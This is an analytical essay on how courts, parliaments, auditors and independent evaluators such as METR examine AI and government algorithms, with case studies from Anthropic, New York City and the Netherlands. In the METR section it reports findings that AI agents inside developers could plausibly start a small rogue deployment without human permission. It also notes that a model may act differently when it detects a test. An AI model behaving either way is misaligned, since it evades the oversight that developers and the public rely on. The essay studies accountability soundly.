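When a court issues a protective order, it decides who may inspect a company's secrets and on what terms. AI developers have begun to admit outside experts without a court order, and they mostly set the terms themselves. Typically, an evaluator studies confidential evidence inside the company, where they can question the developer, and then publishes conclusions while much of the evidence remains confidential. Everyone else can question only the evaluator, who may not be free to answer.

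Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company works this way. Anthropic wants to answer publicly for its decisions, but some relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Whether this works depends on how much of the evidence becomes public.

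### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the OpenAI incident in July 2026, spent much of that autumn studying whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI. If models help build their successors, a company could move on to the next generation before outsiders have assessed the current one.

The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. They also saw training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model, according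 to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so it worked from records and people's accounts.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the text. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR reported that it could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. A table lists what METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress,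 and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

The benchmark evidence stayed in. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score built from many benchmarks, and compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{index points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{index points gained per year before then}}$$

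The main analysis gave an estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. According to Bot Mutiny, the estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

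These figures alone could support almost any answer from "barely faster" to "nearly three times as fast". METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. It based that judgement partly on evidence the public can't see. METR's finding that nothing obvious was about to slow progress is even harder to check because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

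METR reports that much of the redacted material it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore need to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty. If Anthropic had withheld a simple fact, such as the date a model finished training, readers would only need to trust that METR had reported it honestly.

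Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had drawn this distinction about six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but thinks they should not have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish only verdicts, nobody can tell a rigorous verdict from one that is too friendly to the company. She adds that competitors learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, so secrecy slows the spread of good practice. The November assessment falls well short of her standard, mostly for reasons METR did not control.

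Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that outsiders would find it harder to verify METR's work with so much removed. Brinsa reports that he defended the redactions on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive and might help competitors speed up their research. The second reason is better than ordinary commercial secrecy, because if rapid progress is dangerous, publishing a guide to it would add to the danger METR was trying to measure. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which reason explains a particular redaction. An evaluator could judge that. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted versions, and METR judged the redactions justified on balance. In November 2026, METR recorded Anthropic's reason without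 endorsing it.

The argument also doesn't explain why a parliament shouldn't see the material in confidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. The company declined, saying that publishing the redacted parts could accelerate other developers. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he replied that this did not rule out confidential disclosure to his committee and asked for a copy by 11 December. The New Jersey judges made much the same distinction between publishing TrueAllele's code and letting the defence inspect it.

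According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also narrowed the investigation midway through by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Yet Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that the public should be able to follow. It includes a snapshot of the company's own figures, which METR's assessment did not verify. Anthropic says it plans to have outside evaluators monitor such measures.

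### Two versions of the same risk report

Anthropic said in a risk report published in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR also read a private version, in which, as Brinsa describes it, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

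Anthropic could fairly write "not yet by a factor of 2" in its public statement, because its best estimate was slightly under two and it suspected that even this was too high. But readers would probably have taken the sentence to mean that the figure was comfortably below two and that Anthropic was fairly sure of it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) says METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

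The wording mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Outside review was useful here because readers of the public report could not have known that Anthropic had expressed more doubt in private. With Anthropic's permission, METR revealed this without publishing the whole private report. But METR's review appeared almost three months after the public report. Brinsa argues that such delays become more serious as models help to build their successors, because a company may use a model internally long before outsiders have assessed it.

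### When redactions mattered less

An earlier METR project had more participants and fewer important gaps. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against attempts to stop it. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to these conclusions.

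The difference from November is probably due more to the question than to the companies' attitudes. METR could test what agents were able to do by running its own experiments and adding results from public models. But estimating how quickly a company is improving its training methods depends on the information its competitors would most like to have.

| Publication | What METR examined | What the developer could do to the text | Redactions |
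|---|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four developers | Their best internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored them | Redact non-public information, or leave the project silently; no right to approve the report | Little effect on the conclusions |
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal August risk report | Veto publication and redact any part | None |
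| METR's acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redact any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

The October review covered a different part of the same August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's work as relatively lightweight because the reviewers relied solely on the report. Anthropic had more power over this review than over the November assessment, because it could have stopped publication altogether, but it removed nothing. A review by an evaluator who has seen little confidential data contains little to redact, so an absence of redactions is poor evidence that a developer has been open.

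Reviewers with some access can also find ordinary mistakes. In May 2026 METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how the company's staff used its models. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. A reader with only the company's summary probably could not have noticed the mistake.

METR objected less to the miscount than to the survey itself, which it thought provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people are known to answer such questions unreliably. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR published reviews of both the original report and the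 revision it expected, and told readers to refer to the first so that a later correction could not hide the original error.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. An evaluator can therefore check a company's reasoning without judging whether the company was justified in withholding evidence, and readers of a favourable review might easily assume it had done both.

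Timing also limits what outside evaluators can conclude. In March 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A forum deciding before the release would not have had that evidence.

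### Evaluators who need an invitation

METR could do this work only because the developers agreed to it. It accepts no payment from them, but says AI companies have given it access and free tokens for running their models. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is more clearly independent financially than operationally. If every developer withdrew METR's access, it could still test public models but could not do the kind of investigation described here.

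In its report on four developers, METR writes that its need for strong working relationships influenced the project's design and smaller decisions along the way. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any company could also leave without the public learning that it had taken part, so readers cannot know whether companies other than the four named took part and then left.

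Some of these decisions are ordinary caution, since a careful evaluator should omit a weak claim whoever it embarrasses. But nobody outside METR can tell whether a given decision reflects caution or tact. METR acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access, according to Bot Mutiny. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

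METR's dependence did not stop it from reporting the missing evidence and the understatement in the August report while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to do that, but it shows only that METR is willing to publish some unwelcome findings. A company that disliked them could choose a more lenient evaluator next time.

More access doesn't solve that problem. By October Anthropic had brought six METR employees into its offices and given them company equipment, while keeping the authority to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations. Several evaluators might check each other's conclusions, but if the developer selects all of them, each still has a reason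 to stay on good terms with it. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them, but the law requires listed companies to have an audit, so they can't avoid scrutiny by not inviting anyone.

### What developers publish and what the law requires

Most people have no evaluator working for them and rely on what companies publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores major AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. In the 2025 edition, the average fell to about 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people used their models, and the effects of that use.

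The fall is partly an artefact of the researchers adding new indicators and scoring several companies for the first time. The range of scores is more informative. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose most of what the index covers, although IBM has less to lose than a company whose business depends on having the best model. Developers also get credit for disclosing information whether or not they are candid. A sentence such as "not yet by a factor of 2" would count as information about a model's effects on research, however much the developer doubted it.

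California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires some disclosure from developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

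The California law lets developers redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. They must describe and explain each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. This resembles the arrangement METR negotiated with Anthropic, but it doesn't depend on an evaluator's bargaining power. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. The law doesn't require an outside evaluation, so a developer can comply by stating that no outsider was involved.

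The European Union directs more of the detail to its regulator. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content and keep technical documentation to give to the Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. The office's ability to use this information well depends on its staff.

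### Proofs that avoid disclosure

A forum can check some claims without seeing the secret or relying on a trusted person who has seen it. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to check for *procedural regularity*, meaning that an authority has applied the same announced procedure to everyone. The authority would publish a *cryptographic commitment* to its rule before making any decisions. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the contents, but the authority can't change them later without someone noticing. The authority would then accompany each decision with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true while revealing nothing else.

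A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a lender adds $b_1 = 4$ points to an applicant's score for each missed payment and $b_2 = 6$ for each recent loan application, and wants to keep both weights secret. It takes two public numbers, $g$ and $h$, in a system of arithmetic where nobody can feasibly recover an exponent from the result or work out how $g$ and $h$ are related. It picks two random numbers, $r_1 = 7$ and $r_2 = 2$ (in practice they would be enormous), and publishes

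$$C_1 = g^{b_1} h^{r_1}, \qquad C_2 = g^{b_2} h^{r_2}$$

An applicant with $x_1 = 3$ missed payments and $x_2 = 1$ recent application gets a score of $s = 4 \times 3 + 6 \times 1 = 18$. She can combine the two published values herself:

$$C_1^{x_1} C_2^{x_2} = g^{\,b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2}\, h^{\,r_1 x_1 + r_2 x_2} = g^{s} h^{R}$$

The lender tells her $s = 18$ and $R = 7 \times 3 + 2 \times 1 = 23$, and she checks that $g^{18} h^{23}$ matches her own result. If the lender had secretly used harsher weights for her, it would have to find a different score that still passed the check, which is infeasible.

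The check reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the score itself reveals. But the proof can't stop applicants from working out the weights from their scores. If two applicants with different records share their records and scores, they have two equations with two unknowns and can usually solve for both weights.

A neural network needs more elaborate proofs because its calculation isn't a simple weighted sum. The developer publishes a commitment $c$ to the weights $w$. For an input $x$ and an output $y$, it then proves that it knows weights and a random number $r$ such that

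$$c = \text{Com}(w; r) \quad \text{and} \quad y = f_w(x)$$

where $\text{Com}$ is the commitment method and $f_w$ is the model. In effect, it breaks the calculation into elementary steps and proves that each follows from the last, without revealing the values in between. The main obstacle has been cost. In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Anthropic's FlashProve, from 2026, belongs to the same line of work.

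Language models choose each token partly at random, so the proof must also cover the random choices. Otherwise an operator could rerun a case until it got an answer it liked and prove only the last run. Kroll and colleagues faced the same problem with lotteries, such as the one the United States uses to award some visas. They solved it by fixing the source of randomness so that the authority could neither predict nor alter it.

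For an evaluator, the most useful application may be linking a test to the product. If METR tested a model with a known commitment, the developer could later prove that its customers were getting answers from the same model. This would stop a company from submitting one model for testing and selling another, though a model could still behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen's cars would have passed such a proof, because they ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road.

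Such a proof also can't show that the rule is any good. The Dutch probation service could have committed to OxRec's formulas in 2018 and proved that it had applied them exactly to every offender, and the formulas would still have been swapped. If a file wrongly recorded an extra conviction, the proof would show that the tool had correctly processed the wrong number. A developer can prove that a model meets a particular fairness standard on a given set of cases, but someone first has to choose the standard and make sure the cases are genuine.

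Anthropic could now publish a simple cryptographic commitment to the evidence it removed from METR's assessment. A parliament or court that obtained the evidence in three years could then confirm that nobody had altered it in the meantime. Until then, the public could not use any proof to check whether METR had interpreted the evidence sensibly.

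## What courts, parliaments and regulators are able to examine

If Anthropic gives Liam Byrne's committee the full METR assessment, members will still have to make sense of it. They may need a statistician to explain the estimates, staff to read the restored passages closely, and time to question the company before they move on to another inquiry.

A forum's capacity to examine an AI system depends on its legal power to demand evidence, its skill in reading that evidence, the staff and time it has to pursue it, and its access to independent experts. Strength in one area can sometimes make up for weakness in another, as when an outside expert supplies skill that a court lacks. But an expert can't read evidence that the forum has no power to obtain, and a forum with strong powers may be too busy to use them. In the Loomis case, the judges never discussed asking an expert to examine COMPAS in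 confidence.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results on their websites, and tell candidates about the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mostly polices shops and employers, enforces the law.

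The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

If a tool advances 50% of white candidates and 45% of Black candidates, the impact ratio for Black candidates is 0.90. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that the employer should justify. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking it, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

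For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for documents from 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The paper explains why these figures can't prove that more than 370 employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, and there is no formal way to challenge their decision.

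An employer with no audit on its website might not use a hiring algorithm, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might have commissioned an audit and kept the result private. The paper calls this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. According to the paper, the maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more. An employer with a poor result therefore has a reason not to publish it, which may be why nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8.

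The audits that employers do publish can also leave out a lot. Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 they could find up to early November 2024. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found missing demographic data, figures combined in unclear ways, and measures that did not match how employers used the tools. An invented example shows how much the missing data can matter:

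| Candidates | Applied | Advanced by the tool | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Black | 400 | 180 | 45% |
| Race not recorded | 200 | 40 | 20% |

An audit that leaves out the last row reports an impact ratio of 0.90. If everyone in that row were Black, the tool would have advanced 220 of 600 Black candidates, or about 37%, and the ratio would be 0.73. That assumption is extreme, but a reader of the published audit couldn't rule it out. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that the impact ratios of many of the real tools could fall below four-fifths.

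Auditors often can't fill these gaps. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and from the vendors that build the tools. The law places duties only on employers, partly because many vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction. The paper also found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Some of its authors took part in the city's consultation on the rules, so they had a stake in the argument. But Gerchick and colleagues' study of the documents supports the complaint about access to data.

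### Seventeen possible violations against one

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the city's enforcement during the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

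Nobody has fully investigated the 17 possible violations, and some may turn out to be harmless. The sample also came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so it doesn't show what employers that had not published one were doing. The comparison is still a good test of the department's skill, because both sides were reading the same public documents.

According to the Comptroller, the department neither used its workbook for such reviews nor consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, though it could have. Six months earlier, its commissioner had told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert" in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to fill the gap. *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) also says that the technology office had advised on the department's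 rules, so the department had already worked with people who could have helped. Lack of money explains why the department had few specialists of its own, but it doesn't fully explain why it didn't consult the technology office.

Mayuga added that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of their calls went to the wrong place. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department relied on complaints to find violations, so it needed to know whether it received few because employers were complying or because the helpline was misdirecting calls. Even if the helpline worked, candidates who don't know that software rejected them wouldn't call to complain.

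Sources differ on whether the department also lacked legal power. *Null Compliance* reports that Local Law 144 gives the department no proactive investigatory or discovery powers. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the department may look for violations without waiting for a complaint but rarely does. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) says that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence. The sources probably differ because these powers come from the department's general authority and not from Local Law 144. The department did not need a subpoena to find problems in documents that companies had posted on their own websites.

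The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to consult the technology office, check the audits more thoroughly and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that did not depend on complaints, or to investigate all the possible violations in the Comptroller's report. The changes should help the department handle the evidence it receives, but will do little about employers that publish nothing.

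WilmerHale reports that a new mayor has since expanded the department's budget and staff, and that it now has a Research and Analytics Division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decision-making is one of his early priorities. WilmerHale sells legal advice to companies worried about enforcement, so it has reason to emphasise the risk, but its description of the new resources is specific. The department could use those resources to ask a sample of silent employers what software they use and how much weight they give it.

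New York City's government knows little more about its own AI tools. A second state audit found that the city relies on its agencies to report what AI they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson responded that the latest annual report documented a record number of tools. The record number may reflect better reporting, greater use of AI, or both.

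### How the Dutch tax authority selected families

New York's main problem was that the department did not look for problems. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority kept demanding money that many families did not owe, even though parents, journalists, members of parliament and courts had been looking into it for years.

The Dutch state pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and later checks whether they were entitled to it. For more than a decade, the tax authority's benefits department demanded the full amount back from many parents over small errors or missing papers, and treated some as fraudsters. In 2012 Chermaine Leysner, a student with three children under six, received a demand for more than €100,000 in benefits paid since 2008, and her ordeal lasted nine years (Heikkilä, 2022). The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, a month after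 a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice").

The authority chose whom to check partly by using a *risk classification model*. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a risk score and sent those with the highest scores to an official for review. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes it as a decision aid that used nationality as a predictive feature. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* concluded that the authority's risk profiling had led to discrimination and racial profiling, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021).

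Amnesty also reported that the officials who reviewed these applications did not learn why the model had given an application a high score. An official didn't know whether the score was due to the parent's income, her nationality or an inconsistency in her paperwork, so he couldn't set aside a bad reason or tell her why he was checking her. The score might also have made him more suspicious of ordinary mistakes. Studies of how people respond to algorithmic advice, including one with Dutch civil servants, offer evidence on how likely that is.

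The model did not select every family that lost benefits. In 2014, for example, an investigation into a childminding agency in Eindhoven led officials to suspect it of fraud. They extended that suspicion to all of its customers and stopped the benefits of some 300 families. Even a perfectly readable model would not have protected these families, because it had not selected them.

### What parliament and the courts could learn

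The Dutch constitution requires ministers to give members of parliament the information they ask for, unless this would harm the state's interests. Two members, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pressed the government about the benefits for years. Ministers gave incomplete answers. They also generally refused to release documents recording officials' personal views on policy, a practice known as the Rutte doctrine after the prime minister of the time. When parents asked for their own files in 2019, some received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

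In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo concluding that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Parliament did not receive the memo until the autumn of 2020. Any member could have understood it without help from a data scientist. Parliament had the legal right to ask, and some members were very persistent, but ministers decided which documents fell under the exception, and members couldn't challenge a refusal to release a memo they had never heard of.

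Information about the algorithms took even longer to come out. According to VATupdate's *Documents on the Use and Operation of the Tax and Customs Administration* (2023), the finance ministry released 14 documents about the algorithms of the tax and benefits authorities after a request from the investigative programme Argos. It had released an earlier batch in October 2022. By then the government had fallen well over a year earlier, and parliament had already drawn its main conclusions.

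The courts failed for a different reason. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs and prove that they had done so. If a parent could not prove she had paid her full share, the tax authority reclaimed the whole benefit. The highest court for these disputes, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, accepted for years that the law required this.

Suppose childcare cost €12,000 in a year, the benefit was €10,000, and the parent could prove that she had paid €1,500 of her €2,000 share. The proven costs are then €11,500. A proportional rule would give her

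$$\frac{10{,}000}{12{,}000} \times 11{,}500 \approx 9{,}583$$

and she would owe about €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule she owed €10,000.

A judge who accepted the all-or-nothing rule had little reason to ask why the authority had picked this parent, because the missing €500 settled the case. Even a judge who understood machine learning would have ruled against her. The authority also controlled the case files and sometimes gave the courts incomplete ones, which made its conduct harder to challenge, but the courts' interpretation of the law harmed parents more. In October 2019 the Administrative Jurisdiction Division changed its position and allowed benefits in proportion to proven costs. It later reviewed its own rulings and admitted that it had kept to the strict line for too long.

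### How much of the harm came from the model

People often cite the affair as an example of what algorithms can do to vulnerable people. That is partly right, but the model and the law did different kinds of damage. A parent's expected bill depends on three things:

$$\text{expected bill} = P(\text{check}) \times P(\text{error found} \mid \text{check}) \times \text{amount reclaimed}$$

A discriminatory model raises the first term for some groups. The all-or-nothing rule raises the last term for everybody the authority checks. Suppose a quarter of all checks find an error like the one above, and that the model doubles a foreign national's chance of a check from 2% to 4%:

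| | 2% chance of a check | 4% chance of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule (€417 reclaimed) | About €2 | About €4 |
| All-or-nothing rule (€10,000 reclaimed) | €50 | €100 |

With these invented numbers, the model doubles the expected bill and the law multiplies it by 24. The real proportions are unknown, and money is only part of the harm. A state that singles people out by nationality wrongs them even if the check finds nothing. Officials could also decide that a parent had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, which ruled out an ordinary payment plan and could make a large debt ruinous.

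The dates also suggest that the law could ruin families even without the model. Leysner received her bill in 2012, and Amnesty says the model was introduced in 2013. A better model would have spread the checks more fairly, but the families it selected would still have faced the same disproportionate demands. The model's opacity mattered most for the discrimination, because a parent could see the size of her bill but could not know that her nationality had counted against her.

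### Auditors who could read the algorithms

While parents were still waiting for answers, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) was showing that a forum can examine government algorithms if it prepares properly. The Court is a public audit office, not a court of law. It checks how the government spends money and carries out policy, and reports to parliament.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's first study of the subject, *Understanding algorithms* (2021), found that the algorithms it examined could be analysed and "were not black boxes". The government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors developed one in consultation with government organisations. The INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* reports that other audit bodies were keen to do similar work but had struggled because they lacked methods.

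The auditors then applied the list to nine algorithms in use. They chose ones that had a large effect on citizens and businesses or carried a high risk, and covered both simple and complex systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reported these results:

| Organisation and what its algorithm did | Result |
|---|---|
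| Driver-testing office: decided whether people were medically fit to drive | Met all basic requirements |
| Judicial collection agency: matched traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all basic requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency: checked benefit payments | Met all basic requirements |
| Police: forecast where and when crime was likely | Did not check for bias |
| National Office for Identity Data: assessed passport photographs | Could not verify the assessments independently, and had not assessed the consequences for data protection |
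| Directorate-General for Migration: checked whether foreign nationals were already registered | Had outsourced the work without agreeing who was responsible for what |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency: assessed applications for COVID-19 support | Inadequate general IT controls |
| Tax authority's benefits department: awarded housing benefit | Inadequate general IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank: assessed state pension applications | Inadequate general IT controls |

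Much of this is ordinary administration. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. An auditor can discover this by asking for a list of users, without understanding the model. The finding about passport photographs is more technical, but it also starts with a simple question about how the office knows that the software is right.

The auditors deliberately looked for risky algorithms, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate of the share of all Dutch government algorithms that fall short. Meeting the basic requirements also doesn't guarantee that an algorithm's results are correct. The audit predates the spread of large language models in government. Someone who can audit a set of eligibility rules may not be able to explain why a language model rated one applicant above another, but they could check who has access to the model,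 whether anybody has tested it for bias and what the contract says.

The office cannot impose fines, so the consequences depended on ministers and parliament. The minister responsible for digital policy promised to work on the shortcomings with the organisations concerned. The auditors found the reactions of the police and the migration service particularly worrying, because they seemed at odds with her intentions. Parliament's digital affairs committee followed up with written questions, which she answered in October 2022, almost five months after the audit (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2022). The answers came slowly, but members could base their questions on named systems and specific failings, whereas in the benefits affair they had to find out for themselves what to ask.

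The auditors also recognised that stopping an algorithm can cause problems. After the Social Insurance Bank dropped one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

### More systems than auditors

The office has kept up this work, but on a small scale. In February 2025 the interior ministry told parliament that the auditors were examining three algorithms in their annual audit, as in previous years (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). The Algemene Rekenkamer announced that it would examine algorithms at customs and the police in the following round. Its May 2026 report on the justice ministry included a section on iTrechter, a police algorithm, and in June the digital affairs committee asked the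 auditors about that year's reports (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026).

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) surveyed 70 government organisations, which together reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used, including 167 experiments, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. At least 120 were in regular use, and for almost half of those the organisation had paid little or no attention to the risks, according to NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems; risks often unclear* (2024). Only about 5% of the systems were in the public Algorithm Register. The court's report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, argues that parliament can steer the government's use of AI only if it knows what that use is.

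The auditors would need 40 years to examine 120 systems at three a year. They don't need to examine them all, since they can pick the riskiest and leave routine checks to the organisations. But any selection can miss something important. OxRec, with its swapped formulas, had been in use for four years when the office published its nine audits, none of which covered it.

### The European Union's new regulators

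The EU's AI Act is meant to provide all four parts of forum capacity in advance. The Commission's AI Office can request documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model through an interface or by examining its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A scientific panel can alert the Office to dangerous models. Developers who refuse can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper, these powers go well beyond what Anthropic granted METR.

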